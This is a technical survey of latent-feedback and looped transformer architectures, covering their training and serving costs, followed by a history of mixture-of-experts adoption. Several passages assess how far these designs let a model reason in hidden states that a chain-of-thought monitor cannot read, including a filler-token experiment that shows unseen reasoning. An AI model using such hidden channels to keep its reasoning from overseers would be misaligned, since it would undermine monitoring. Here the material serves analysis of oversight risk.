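Latent feedback changes what a model passes from one step to the next. Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in December 2024, reasons without writing tokens. It sends hidden states back to the first layer, and the researchers call each one a "continuous thought". After a set number of these, the model switches back to text and answers.

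An ordinary model can't do this immediately, because its first layer has only ever received tokens. Hao and colleagues trained Coconut in stages, developing its hidden reasoning from reasoning that people had written. The model first learned to write full solutions. They then replaced the first written step with one or more continuous thoughts, then the second step, and so on, until only continuous thoughts remained between the question and the answer. When they skipped these stages and trained the model only on questions and answers, it did no better than a model with no chain of thought.

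*To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, a Quanta Magazine article republished by TRAILS, reports that the team used GPT-2, an old OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, to compare Coconut with a version trained to write its reasoning. On one logic test, both scored 98.8%, but Coconut used about a tenth as many tokens. On another, which required choosing among many options, Coconut scored 97% against 77.5% and used a third as many tokens. On school mathematics, Coconut scored 34% against 43%, but used about 8 forward passes per problem instead of 25.

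Hao and colleagues think that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps, so the model can explore branches together before committing to one. To test this, they interrupted the hidden reasoning, made the model continue in text, and measured the probability it gave to each next step. The probabilities were spread over several branches and shifted as the reasoning went on. This is some evidence for their view, but a version that received identical blank "pause" tokens instead of its own hidden states did almost as well on the same logic test. Extra computing time may therefore explain much of the result, and the content of the continuous thoughts may add little.

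Soft Thinking, a method published in 2025, keeps a link with words. It feeds back a weighted average of the model's likely next tokens, with the probabilities as weights. If the model gives "3" a probability of 0.6 and "7" a probability of 0.4, the next input is

0.6 × (numbers for "3") + 0.4 × (numbers for "7")

The method needs no further training, and a monitor can print the words and weights at every step. These ranked word lists are harder to follow than a paragraph, and a reader can't be sure the model treats a mixture of two words as a choice between them. Still, the mixtures are much easier to inspect than raw hidden states. The DiffusionGemma experiment offers some support for this approach, since restricting the model's hidden lists to a few likely tokens did not reduce its ability.

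### Why feedback makes training slow

Transformers replaced recurrent neural networks largely because they could process a whole text at once during training. The training text already exists, so the model doesn't have to write one token before it can start work on the next. Each layer needs only results from lower layers, so all the tokens can go through layer 1 together, then layer 2, and so on to the top, where the model predicts the next token at every position. Training a 28-layer model on a 4,096-token text takes 28 rounds of computation, each handling all 4,096 tokens in parallel.

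Looping the layers within each token adds rounds, but the model still processes the tokens in parallel. Running the 28 layers four times takes 112 rounds. Dehghani and colleagues designed the Universal Transformer this way so that the number of sequential steps would depend on how many times the model revises each token, not on the length of the text.

With latent feedback, layer 1 can't start on the second token until layer 28 has finished the first. The same text now takes 4,096 × 28 = 114,688 rounds, one after another. The total arithmetic hardly changes, but a chip built to do thousands of calculations at once is idle most of the time. This problem disappears once the model is in use, because it has to write one token at a time anyway. Wang and colleagues estimate that their feedback adds less than 1% to the computation for each token the model writes.

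Training Coconut takes an extra forward pass for each continuous thought. This is practical for a few thoughts in a small model, but not for the thousands of steps that a frontier model may write.

The Full-bandwidth Transformer uses an approximation. On the first pass, Wang and colleagues run the whole text through the model in the ordinary way. They then shift every final hidden state one position to the right, combine it with the token there, and run the whole text again. Each pass handles all the tokens in parallel, so two or three passes can stand in for thousands of sequential steps. The combination works like a set of valves:

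input = (W₁ × previous hidden state) ⊙ σ(W₂ × token)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token determines how much of each part gets through.

Three passes let information travel only two tokens ahead, but an answer may run to thousands. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained with one and two passes became unstable when the feedback continued for longer. When 3% of the training batches used three passes, the model stayed stable for 1,000 passes, though they don't know exactly why. They used no feedback for at least the first three-quarters of training, which limited the extra computation. Their billion-parameter models, trained on up to 400 billion tokens, matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text.

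### Adding feedback to a finished model

Developers might be more willing to try feedback if they could add it to an existing model. *The Temporal Residual* (Cai, Zhu and Arora, November 2026) did this with a 4.2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. It gave each token a second list of numbers alongside its ordinary hidden state. Every layer can read from both lists and adds its results to both, and the second list carries over to the next token. The weight for reading the second list is zero at the start of training, so the altered model initially behaves exactly like the original. It then gradually learns how much to use the list. The change adds 2,752 parameters.

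After 5 billion tokens of further training, the model scored 7 points higher on AIME 2024 and 13 points higher on AIME 2025 than a standard model given the same data, and its solutions were 9% to 16% shorter. Training took six passes over each text and sent the training signal back through two of them, so each token in the main training stage required about 2.9 times as much compute. The advantage on competition mathematics remained when Cai and colleagues accounted for the extra compute, but the two models were level on a broader set of tests.

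Other feedback designs did worse when added to a finished model. ByteDance's Recycler (2026) adds the previous token's final state to the next input. When Cai and colleagues tried it in a smaller experiment, it improved text prediction only 20% as much as the Temporal Residual did. They couldn't get the Full-bandwidth Transformer to beat the standard model. Both designs were meant mainly for models trained with feedback from an earlier stage, so these results don't show that they are worse in general.

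TRAILS reports that Hao had expected leading companies to adopt latent reasoning slowly because it would require heavy re-engineering. The Temporal Residual makes that obstacle look smaller, at least for a model of this size, but reinforcement learning remains difficult. The model writes its solutions with exact, token-by-token feedback, while the training software scores them with a few parallel passes, in effect using a slightly different model. When Cai and colleagues ignored this mismatch, accuracy on their practice problems fell from 76% to 13% within 50 training steps. They solved the problem by storing every carried state and reusing it in training. This fix is exact only if the solutions come from the current version of the model, and faster training systems often use solutions from a slightly older one.

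Research on latent feedback is moving quickly. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) cites two papers from November 2026 alone, one proposing a scaling law for latent-feedback models and another adapting a method for generating text faster. But the largest latent-feedback models with detailed published results still have only a few billion parameters, far fewer than the looped models in the SMELT study.

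### Capacity and use

The main theoretical case for latent feedback is that a hidden state can hold far more information than a token can convey. In the example model, a token conveys at most about 17 bits (log₂ of the number of tokens in the vocabulary), while a hidden state has room for 32,768 bits, as much as about 1,900 tokens. A predictable token conveys much less than the maximum. Choosing one that already had a 90% probability conveys only about 0.15 bits. On this view, a model that reasons in text loses nearly everything it has worked out each time it writes a token, and has to work much of it out again.

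This argument has two problems. First, a standard transformer doesn't lose the information, because earlier results stay in the KV cache, as Wang and colleagues point out. Feedback mostly adds a route back to the lower layers, and the number of bits is a poor measure of how valuable that route is.

The second problem is that a model may not use all the room it has for information. Much of a hidden state's theoretical capacity lies in fine numerical detail, which later layers would have to learn to read. Sometimes a model learns to ignore the channel completely. Geiping and colleagues report a failed training run in which the model discarded the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops gave the same result as one. Cai and colleagues had a similar outcome with a version of their model trained on only two passes. It was the best of eight versions on the usual measure, how well a model predicts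 text during training, but the carried state brought no benefit when it wrote answers.

A better test is to remove the carried state and see what the model can no longer do. Cai and colleagues trained their model on solutions in which meaningless filler tokens replaced part of the reasoning. It got 21% of GSM8K problems right when it answered immediately and 40% after a thousand filler tokens, with no visible reasoning in either case. A standard model trained the same way gained nothing from the filler. When the researchers set the carried state to zero, the improvement disappeared. This is good evidence that the model did useful reasoning that no reader could see.

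This hidden reasoning is still weak. A thousand tokens in a 32-layer model allow a hidden chain of up to 32,000 layers, but this raised the score on school mathematics by only 19 percentage points. Even the standard version scored above 90% with written reasoning. The gap may shrink with larger models and more training, but for now the bit count greatly overstates how much reasoning the feedback can take out of the text.

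### Placing the designs on the four levels

| Design | What repeats or carries over | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | All layers, two passes | 1 |
| Ouro | All layers, four passes | 1 |
| Universal Transformer | One layer, six or more steps or a learned number | 2 |
| Geiping and colleagues' model | Four middle layers, with the number of loops set by the operator | 2 |
| Mixture-of-Recursions | Shared layers, with up to four passes depending on the token | 2 |
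| Full-bandwidth Transformer | Hidden state together with each token | Feedback, but not clearly level 3 |
| Temporal Residual | Second list of numbers together with each token | Feedback, but below level 3 |
| Soft Thinking | Weighted mixture of tokens | 3 if mixtures count as unreadable |
| Coconut | Hidden state in place of a token | 3 |

None of these designs reaches level 4, because none passes hidden states between agents. Mixture-of-Recursions belongs at level 2 because its number of passes varies, but the published models are no deeper than the standard transformers they were compared with, so it is less worrying than Geiping and colleagues' model. The Temporal Residual falls short of level 3 in normal use because it shortens the text by 16% at most. The version trained with filler tokens reaches level 3 because it can answer with no written reasoning, but it is far less accurate.

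Which of the two families a model belongs to also depends on how a developer runs it. Geiping and colleagues normally start each token of their looped model from random numbers. They found that they could start it from the previous token's final state instead, which turns the model into one with latent feedback. The model then needed one or two fewer loops on average, even though they hadn't trained it to work that way.

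Saving memory can have the same effect. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each pass normally needs its own KV cache, so memory use grows with the number of loops. Zhu and colleagues tried keeping only the cache from Ouro's fourth pass while the model was writing. This cut the cache's memory use to a quarter, and the smaller model's GSM8K score went from 78.9% to 78.8%. But sharing a cache lets information travel back down the stack between tokens. In that 24-layer model, each new token can add three passes, or 72 layers, to the hidden chain. Over 1,000 tokens the chain could reach about 72,000 layers, compared with 96 when each pass has its own cache. Nobody has shown that Ouro uses this route for reasoning, and it wasn't trained with a shared cache. But an outsider who knew only that the model makes four passes would miss the feedback and put the model at level 1.

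## Which costs these architectures cut and which they raise

A looped model stores fewer weights than an ordinary model of the same depth, but it does about as much arithmetic. Whether that makes it cheaper depends on which costs a developer most needs to reduce.

Training takes computation for every token the model learns from. After training, the weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run the model. The chips also have to reread the weights as the model writes, which can take longer than the arithmetic. The KV cache takes up more of the same memory and grows with every conversation a machine is handling. Customers pay for output tokens, usually including the chain of thought, and have to wait for them. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to write many complete attempts at each problem before it can learn from them.

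### Fewer weights, but no less work

The table shows which resources looping saves by comparing Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with two ordinary models. The rows for weights, computation and cache draw on Raschka, and the others follow from how the chips work.

| Cost | Compared with 22 layers run once | Compared with 44 separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights in the layers | Same | Half |
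| Computation per token | About double | About the same |
| Memory traffic for weights | Up to double | About the same |
| KV cache | Double | Same |
| Waiting time per token | Up to double | About the same |
| Output tokens per answer | May fall | No clear reason to fall |
| Text for reinforcement learning | Up to double per token, perhaps with fewer tokens | About the same |

Looping cuts even Nanbeige's parameter count by only about 43%, from the roughly 5.25 billion it would have with 44 separate layers to 3 billion. The saving is less than half because the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back hold about a quarter of the 3 billion parameters, and looping doesn't shrink them.

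### Training compute

Many studies compare a looped model with an ordinary one that has the same number of parameters, which lets the looped model use more computation. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that because Ouro's 2.6-billion-parameter model makes four passes, it should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters.

In *SMELT*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept computation per token, stored parameters and KV cache nearly equal. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of each layer's many feed-forward blocks, or experts, so they could add parameters without adding much computation.

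In one pair, the ordinary model has 12 layers, hidden states of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. The looped model runs its middle six layers twice, for 18 layer runs in total. To offset the computation added by the six extra runs, the researchers cut the hidden state to 1,056 numbers. This made each expert smaller, so they raised the number of experts to 288 per layer. They also adjusted the attention step to stop the cache from growing. The looped model uses about 3% more computation per token and has 0.4% more parameters, and its cache size is within 4% of the ordinary model's.

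They trained 16 such pairs, with up to 54 billion parameters outside the token tables, and fitted curves showing how loss (the prediction error that training reduces) falls as computation grows. The saving is

saving = 1 − (computation for the looped model ÷ computation for the ordinary model at equal loss)

In training runs of 10²⁰ operations, looping saved 6.8% to 10.0%, depending on what share of the experts each token used. At 10²¹, it saved 14.7% to 18.0%. The often-quoted range of 6.8% to 18% combines these two sizes of training run. The 95% interval around the 18.0% figure is 8% to 28%. Extending the curves to 10²² gives savings of about 20% to 24%, but two of the three intervals there reach down to zero. *SMELT* cautions that predicting results at 10²⁵ operations would require training runs at that scale.

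Code benefited most, with an estimated saving of 20.4%, compared with 14.8% for web text. Three or four passes did worse than two, because the model had to be even narrower to offset the extra passes.

Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopTitan*, question whether looping accounts for SMELT's gains, since SMELT's recipe also makes the model deeper and narrower and divides it into smaller experts. They built a comparison model without looping. It had 18 separate layers and half as many experts in each of the middle 12, which kept the total number of parameters almost unchanged. Compared with the standard model, the looped model reduced prediction error by 6.3 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, and the comparison model reduced it by 7.0. Switching the standard model to a newer optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, reduced it by 23.6.

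This is good evidence that small mixture-of-experts models don't need loops to get SMELT's gains. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, because Tian and colleagues' largest runs used about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations. That is not far above the smallest budget for which SMELT reports a saving, and well below the 10²¹ at which the saving is clearest. The two studies' results for ordinary models also differ. Models with 18 separate layers did worse than models with 12 in SMELT, but better in LoopTitan. SMELT trained its models for much longer relative to their size, which may explain the difference.

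The token passes through 18 layers instead of 12 in both a looped model and a deeper ordinary one, so developers who choose the deeper model add just as much hidden serial computation.

Equal computation also doesn't guarantee equal training time, because chips work less efficiently when they have to do more steps in sequence. Gao and colleagues therefore matched training time when they compared their Loopie model, which has 20 billion parameters and runs 27 layers twice, with an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model with 48 layers. Loopie does about 1.42 times as much nominal computation per token, yet each training step took about as long, because storing fewer layers reduced the memory needed for intermediate results and let each chip process twice as much text at once. Loopie overtook the ordinary model after about 600 billion training tokens. A model in use doesn't keep those intermediate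 results, so this memory saving doesn't offset the extra computation after training.

Loops can also seem to add little training time when they run on idle hardware. *UpLoop: Upcycling Large Language Models with Gated Loop* (2026) reports that going from one pass to three raised the time per training step only from 17.4 to 18.4 seconds. But the chips were only 22.5% busy at the start, so the extra passes filled spare capacity. On chips that were already busy, the same passes would add much more time. Memory use also rose, from about 40 to 95 gibibytes by the fourth pass.

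Developers can also save training computation by adding loops late in training. *UpLoop: Training Looped Transformers via Upcycling at No Extra Pretraining Compute* (2026), a different paper with the same main title, does this while keeping total training computation equal to an ordinary model's. The last stage uses more computation per token, so an earlier stage has to use less. The Chinese company Z.ai added loops to part of an already trained model to make GLM-5.4, released in November 2026. According to Tian and colleagues, this took about 10% more training computation, and Z.ai acknowledged that looped models trained from scratch still do worse than ordinary ones at equal computation. That conflicts with SMELT's result, and no published experiment at frontier scale resolves the disagreement.

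### Weights and cache compete for memory

Tian and colleagues ran the middle six layers of their 12-layer model twice, without narrowing the model to offset the extra computation. Computation rose by 31% and the KV cache by 50%, while the number of stored weights stayed the same. Computation rose by less than 50% because the output step, which makes up a large share of a small model's computation, still ran only once. The error fell by 0.0115 bits per byte. Doubling the number of experts lowered it by 0.0093 bits per byte, with almost no change in computation or cache but 97% more stored weights.

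These two ways of improving the model use memory differently. Doubling the experts adds about 1.28 billion parameters, or 2.55 gigabytes at two bytes each, however many people use the model. The second pass adds 3,072 bytes of cache for every token in every open conversation. The two are equal at

2.55 billion ÷ 3,072 ≈ 830,000 tokens

Looping and adding experts use the same amount of memory at about eight open conversations of 100,000 tokens each. On a laptop with one user, looping saves a lot of memory. On a server with dozens of long conversations open, it would use more than the extra experts. The crossover point is specific to this small model, but the trade-off exists at any size.

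A third option is to train on more text. Tian and colleagues estimate that spending the second pass's additional computation this way would have lowered the error by 13.4, slightly more than the second pass did. A developer with enough good text would do better to train for longer because, unlike longer training, the second pass adds computation to every answer.

### When shorter answers pay for the loops

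A more expensive token can still lead to a cheaper answer if the model needs fewer of them. Let m be the factor by which looping multiplies the cost of each token, and f the fraction of the original tokens that the model still needs. Then

relative cost of an answer = m × f

and looping saves money when the result is below one. With m = 1.5 and f = 0.6, the answer costs 0.9 times as much, a saving of 10%. With f = 0.8, it costs 1.2 times as much. The break-even point is f = 1/m, or about 0.67, so the model would have to cut its writing by a third.

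Counting only the layers gives these thresholds:

| Design | m | Largest f that breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the layers run twice | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Middle half run three times | 2 | 0.50 |
| All layers run twice | 2 | 0.50 |
| All layers run four times | 4 | 0.25 |

SMELT avoids the problem by narrowing the model. Its m is about 1.03, so shortening the text by just 3% would roughly offset it.

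The formula leaves out the prompt, which doesn't get shorter and which the looped model also processes at the higher cost. If p is the prompt's share of the original cost, the relative cost becomes m × (p + (1 − p) × f). Prices aren't the same as costs, but they give a rough idea of p. Z.ai charged $0.26 per million tokens for cached input to its earlier model GLM-5.1 and $4.40 per million for output. If an agent rereads 10,000 cached tokens and writes 1,000, the prompt makes up 37% of its bill. With m = 1.5 and f = 0.6, the relative cost is then 1.12, so the 10% saving becomes a 12% increase. Agents that read much more than they write gain little from shorter reasoning.

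Developers say that looping shortens answers. Thinking Machines Lab says that Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times for each token, needs fewer tokens to reach the right answer (announcement quoted in Willison 2026, *GLM-5.4*). If those layers are half the model and the company hasn't made the model narrower, looping doubles the computation per token, so the model would have to use half as many tokens to keep total computation the same.

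A model may also use fewer tokens because it is better overall, and so makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, rather than because it loops. Raschka notes that GPT-6 Astra needs fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reach the same accuracy. But Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol, so Sol needs only about 56% as many as Luna. To measure f for looping, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in the loops, then compare how many tokens they use at equal accuracy.

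### The price of latent feedback

Latent feedback makes almost the opposite tradeoff. Writing each token takes less than 1% more compute, and the extra storage is small, but training takes more compute because it makes several passes over each text.

A developer recovers that expense if

(t − 1) × T < (1 − m × f) × S

T is the cost of training the ordinary model, t is the factor by which feedback multiplies that cost, and S is the cost of all the answers the ordinary model would give over its lifetime. The Temporal Residual shortened solutions by 9% to 16%. If f = 0.88 and m = 1.01, feedback saves about 11% on each answer. The result then depends mostly on how much of the training uses feedback.

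| Training with feedback | t | Lifetime answering cost needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Last 5%, at 2.9 times the cost | 1.095 | 0.9 × T |
| Last quarter, at twice the cost | 1.25 | 2.2 × T |
| All of it, at 2.9 times the cost | 2.9 | 17 × T |

The factor of 2.9 comes from the Temporal Residual's main training stage, and the last-quarter case resembles the Full-bandwidth Transformer's schedule. The figures for f are optimistic, because the 9% to 16% comes from competition mathematics and the Full-bandwidth Transformer's shorter reasoning disappeared after instruction training. If f returns to one, the answers are no cheaper, and feedback is worthwhile only if it improves performance. There is some evidence that it does, since the Full-bandwidth Transformer roughly matched ordinary models trained on 1.5 times as much text. That gain would justify training that costs about 1.25 times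 as much, if it holds for models much larger than a billion parameters.

### Does reinforcement learning change the calculation?

Parallel training helps less in reinforcement learning because the model has to write its attempts one token at a time. By this argument, as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, they lose less by choosing a design that trains poorly in parallel. The argument matters for latent feedback but hardly for looping, which can still be trained in parallel.

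The argument is right about the direction but easy to overstate. Let g be the share of the training budget that pays for writing attempts, and s the factor by which feedback multiplies the cost of the rest. Ignoring the small overhead per written token,

relative training cost = (1 − g) × s + g × f

With s = 2.9 and f = 0.88, training with feedback costs 2.7 times as much as training without it when attempts take 10% of the budget, and 1.9 times as much when they take half. Attempts would have to take about 94% of the budget for the two to cost the same. But if the developer uses feedback for only the last 5% of the work other than attempts, s falls to 1.095, and training costs 0.99 times as much when attempts take half the budget. Being able to add feedback to a nearly finished model therefore reduces the extra cost more than the growth of reinforcement learning does.

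The argument also assumes that writing one token at a time wastes the chips, but a developer can keep them busy by running thousands of attempts side by side. Some of the delay also comes from outside the model, and feedback can't shorten it. When a model learns to use a computer, as Raschka describes, it receives a screenshot, chooses a click, and waits for the machine to carry it out before it sees the next screenshot.

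Reinforcement learning with latent feedback also requires extra storage. The usual software still runs the learning step in parallel, so developers have to save the carried states, as the Temporal Residual's developers did.

### Which pressures matter most

The main motive is probably to get more out of a given number of weights, at least for looping. Looping certainly makes a network deeper without adding parameters, and Z.ai gives this as a reason for GLM-5.4's design in a statement Willison quotes. Maier (2026) reports in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* that Z.ai claims the 750-billion-parameter model is comparable to models with 2 to 3 trillion. At one byte per parameter, that would save at least 1,250 gigabytes of memory. But Maier notes that the release included no benchmark scores for the model, so the size of the saving is unproven.

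A second aim is cheaper answers, and the commercial pressure for them may well be stronger, since Kahn reports that many businesses are complaining about the cost of frontier models. Kahn also describes looping as a way to use less computing power for each prompt. It can do that if the looped model replaces a larger one or writes much less, but each extra pass adds computation. The complaints are evidence that customers want lower prices, but they don't show that looping will lower them.

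Training compute ranks third because the best estimate of the saving is modest and LoopTitan casts doubt on whether loops cause it. Reinforcement learning ranks last for now because it gives an advantage only to latent feedback, and only under certain training schedules. Detailed figures on what developers spend on training, reinforcement learning and answering customers could change this order.

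A memory shortage would make smaller sets of weights more valuable, but it would also make keeping a separate KV cache for every pass more expensive. Developers would then have a stronger reason to share one cache between passes, even though sharing can add hidden depth.

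## How mixture of experts spread

Mixture of experts is the earlier efficiency technique most like looping. Developers normally have to choose either one before training begins, and both change how a model computes every token and are meant to improve performance for the same amount of computation. Most leading open models now use mixture of experts, but no developer confirmed using it in a frontier model until about seven years after the modern version appeared in 2017.

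### How routing works

In some or all of its layers, a mixture-of-experts model has several experts in place of the single feed-forward step. A router scores every expert against the token's hidden state, h. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores, converts those scores into weights that add up to one, and combines the experts' outputs:

output = g₁ × expert₁(h) + … + gₖ × expertₖ(h)

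The model doesn't run the other experts, so it has two sizes: the total parameters it has to store and the active parameters it uses for any one token.

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe an open model from the French company Mistral that has 32 layers, with eight experts in each, and uses two experts per token. An expert consists of three tables of 4,096 × 14,336 weights, or about 176 million parameters. One expert in every layer adds up to 5.64 billion, and everything else in the model, mainly the attention steps, comes to 1.6 billion. So

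total = 8 × 5.64 + 1.6 ≈ 46.7 billion

active = 2 × 5.64 + 1.6 ≈ 12.9 billion

Mixtral matched or beat Meta's Llama 2 70B on most tests with less than a fifth as many active parameters. Its experts aren't specialists in particular subjects, though. Jiang and colleagues found that Mixtral used almost the same mix of experts for biology and philosophy papers, while it consistently sent indentation in computer code to particular ones.

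### From a 1991 idea to the usual design

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) traces mixture of experts to a 1991 paper by Jacobs and colleagues. In most of the work that followed, the mixture was the whole model instead of one part of a larger network. The classic gate also gave every expert some weight, so the computer had to run them all and saved no computation.

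Shazeer and colleagues saved computation by making the selection sparse. They put a layer of up to thousands of experts between the layers of a recurrent network. One version with 4.3 billion parameters used 6% of the computation of the best published model and predicted text slightly better after the same number of passes through the data. Their largest model had 137 billion parameters.

Google researchers then applied the technique to transformers. In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a translation model with 600 billion parameters in four days. Their best dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) had 2.3 billion parameters, took more than ten times as much computing time and translated less well. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) trained models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. One of their smaller models, with 64 experts,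 matched a dense model's quality in a seventh of the training time.

These early models had enormous numbers of parameters but used a very small share of them for each token. In December 2021, *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a model that used a larger share, 96.6 billion out of 1.2 trillion. It outperformed GPT-3 on average across 29 tasks with about half the computation per token. Even so, Du and colleagues wrote that such models were "not yet common", and every mixture-of-experts model in their comparison came from Google.

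| Date | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GShard | 600 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.25% |
| January 2021 | Switch-C | 1.6 trillion | 1.5 billion | 0.1% |
| December 2021 | GLaM | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | 8% |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 28% |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
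| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% |
| January 2026 | Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 3.3% |
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without describing its architecture. Reports that it was a mixture of experts circulated within months, but OpenAI didn't confirm them, and Silicon Wire's *The MoE Revolution* still lists GPT-4 with the word "reportedly". Google said in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 used a mixture of experts.

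The Chinese company DeepSeek tested its design in DeepSeek-V2 earlier in 2024, then scaled it up in DeepSeek-V3. According to DeepSeek (2024), all but the first three of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers use experts. Each of those layers has 256 experts, from which the router picks eight for each token, plus one shared expert that every token uses. Meta followed in April 2025 with Llama 4, its first mixture-of-experts series (Jackson, 2025, *Meta Unveils Llama 4 AI Series Featuring New Expert-Based Architecture*). Both released models have 17 billion active parameters, with 16 experts in one and 128 in the other, according to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). OpenAI first confirmed that it used mixture of experts that August, in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and only for those two open models.

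By 2026, small companies were using the technique too. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, describes one example, Trinity Large, from the American start-up Arcee AI. ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* calls it the shared design of every major open-weight frontier model released in 2025 and 2026. It is harder to tell how many closed models use it. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency's blog, describes their use of the technique as rumoured, with Anthropic's Claude models as an exception. This understates the evidence for Google's models, and the blog is too weak a source to settle whether Claude models use the technique.

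### What held it back

Fedus and colleagues blamed the slow uptake on complexity, communication overhead, unstable training and the success of dense models. Developers had little reason to take on a difficult design while they could improve results by making a familiar one bigger.

Part of the complexity came from keeping the experts equally busy. Shazeer and colleagues found that routers tend to settle on a few favourites, which then train faster and attract even more tokens. They added a penalty for uneven use. Fedus and colleagues simplified it to

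penalty = α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

Here N is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens an expert receives, P is the average probability the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four equally used experts the penalty is α, and if one expert gets everything it is 4α. But a strong penalty makes the model worse, because it pushes tokens away from the experts that suit them best. DeepSeek therefore relied mainly on a small adjustment to each expert's score, which the software lowered for overloaded experts and raised for underused ones after each training step. The adjustment affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight their outputs get.

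Communication was a problem because the experts don't all fit on one chip. In every expert layer, a token's hidden state has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back again. Lepikhin and colleagues made this easier to program with GShard. Developers marked how to divide a few key tables, and GShard's compiler worked out the rest. Fedus and colleagues reduced the traffic by sending each token to a single expert. At DeepSeek-V3's scale, communication would still have taken about as long as computation. DeepSeek therefore sent each token to at most four machines and scheduled the transfers to run while the chips did other work, which hid nearly all of the delay.

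Training was unstable partly because routers are sensitive to rounding. If ten experts each score 128 and an eleventh scores 128.5, a common 16-bit number format can round the 128.5 down to 128, which cuts the eleventh expert's probability from 14% to 9%. Fedus and colleagues used 32-bit numbers inside the router and 16-bit elsewhere, which stabilised most of their models with almost no loss of speed. Their 395-billion-parameter model was still sometimes unstable.

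*ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022) then added a penalty on large router scores, which keeps them in a range where rounding errors are small. All three runs with the penalty were stable, compared with four of six without it, and quality improved slightly. Other remedies also stabilised training but made the model worse. Three runs are thin evidence for the penalty itself. There is stronger evidence that developers had the general problem under control by 2024, because DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens without having to go back to an earlier saved version.

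Early mixture-of-experts models also did worse than expected after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. Fedus and colleagues' 395-billion-parameter model predicted text better than Google's dense T5 model but scored 87.5 to T5's 89.3 on a set of language tasks. Zoph and colleagues traced the problem to overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely. Their sparse model did worse than a dense one on a task with 250 training examples but better on a task with more than 100,000. Smaller batches and higher learning rates helped, while settings copied from dense models could remove most of the sparse model's advantage. Practice was also shifting away from fine-tuning models for each task. Du and colleagues instead tested GLaM by putting a few examples, or none, in the prompt.

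Memory is the one obstacle that remains. Fedus and colleagues tried training a small dense model to imitate a large sparse one, but a model 99% smaller kept only 28% of the sparse model's improvement in quality. Developers have mostly dealt with this by running the models on more chips. The smallest unit that DeepSeek-V3 uses to generate answers has 320 chips. OpenAI instead stored gpt-oss-120b's expert weights at low precision so that the model fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

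Large installations work well only with many users. If a router picks k of n experts for each of b tokens, each expert receives about kb/n tokens at a time. DeepSeek-V3 picks eight of 256 experts, so a batch of 8,192 tokens gives each expert only about 256 tokens. A busy chat service can fill batches of that size, but a laptop can't. The growth of such services after 2022 probably helped the technique spread as much as any of the engineering fixes did, though no published data separate the two effects.

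### How long adoption took

GPT-4 is the first frontier model to use mixture of experts if unconfirmed reports count, and Gemini 1.5 is the first whose developer confirmed it. DeepSeek-V3 is a useful third end point because anyone can check its architecture in the published weights, and DeepSeek found it comparable with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GLaM came earlier, but Google never released it. Mixtral fails the test of matching the best public model of six months earlier. In a December 2023 ranking based on users' preferences, it scored 1121, compared with 1192 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

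The table gives the lag in years from five possible starting points.

| Starting point | To GPT-4 (reported) | To Gemini 1.5 (confirmed) | To DeepSeek-V3 (open weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original idea, 1991 | 32 | 33 | 34 |
| Sparse layer for language, January 2017 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| Large transformer, June 2020 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Single-expert routing, January 2021 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Penalty on large router scores, February 2022 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

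A forecaster could therefore report a lag of anywhere from one to 34 years. The best start date is January 2017, when Shazeer and colleagues published their paper, which gives a lag of 6.2 years to reported use and 7.1 to confirmed use. The paper tested models with billions of parameters, so this date also marks the first large-scale demonstration. The 1991 paper doesn't count as a start because the rule for first papers requires a network that works with language. Shazeer and colleagues mention a 2016 translation system by Garmash and Monz that used a gate to combine several finished models. It wasn't the sparse design that later spread, and counting it would add at most about a year to the lag.

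The 2020 date is defensible for measuring how quickly the technique spread once it worked in transformers. The 2022 date is much harder to defend, because nobody could have known then that the main obstacles were nearly gone.

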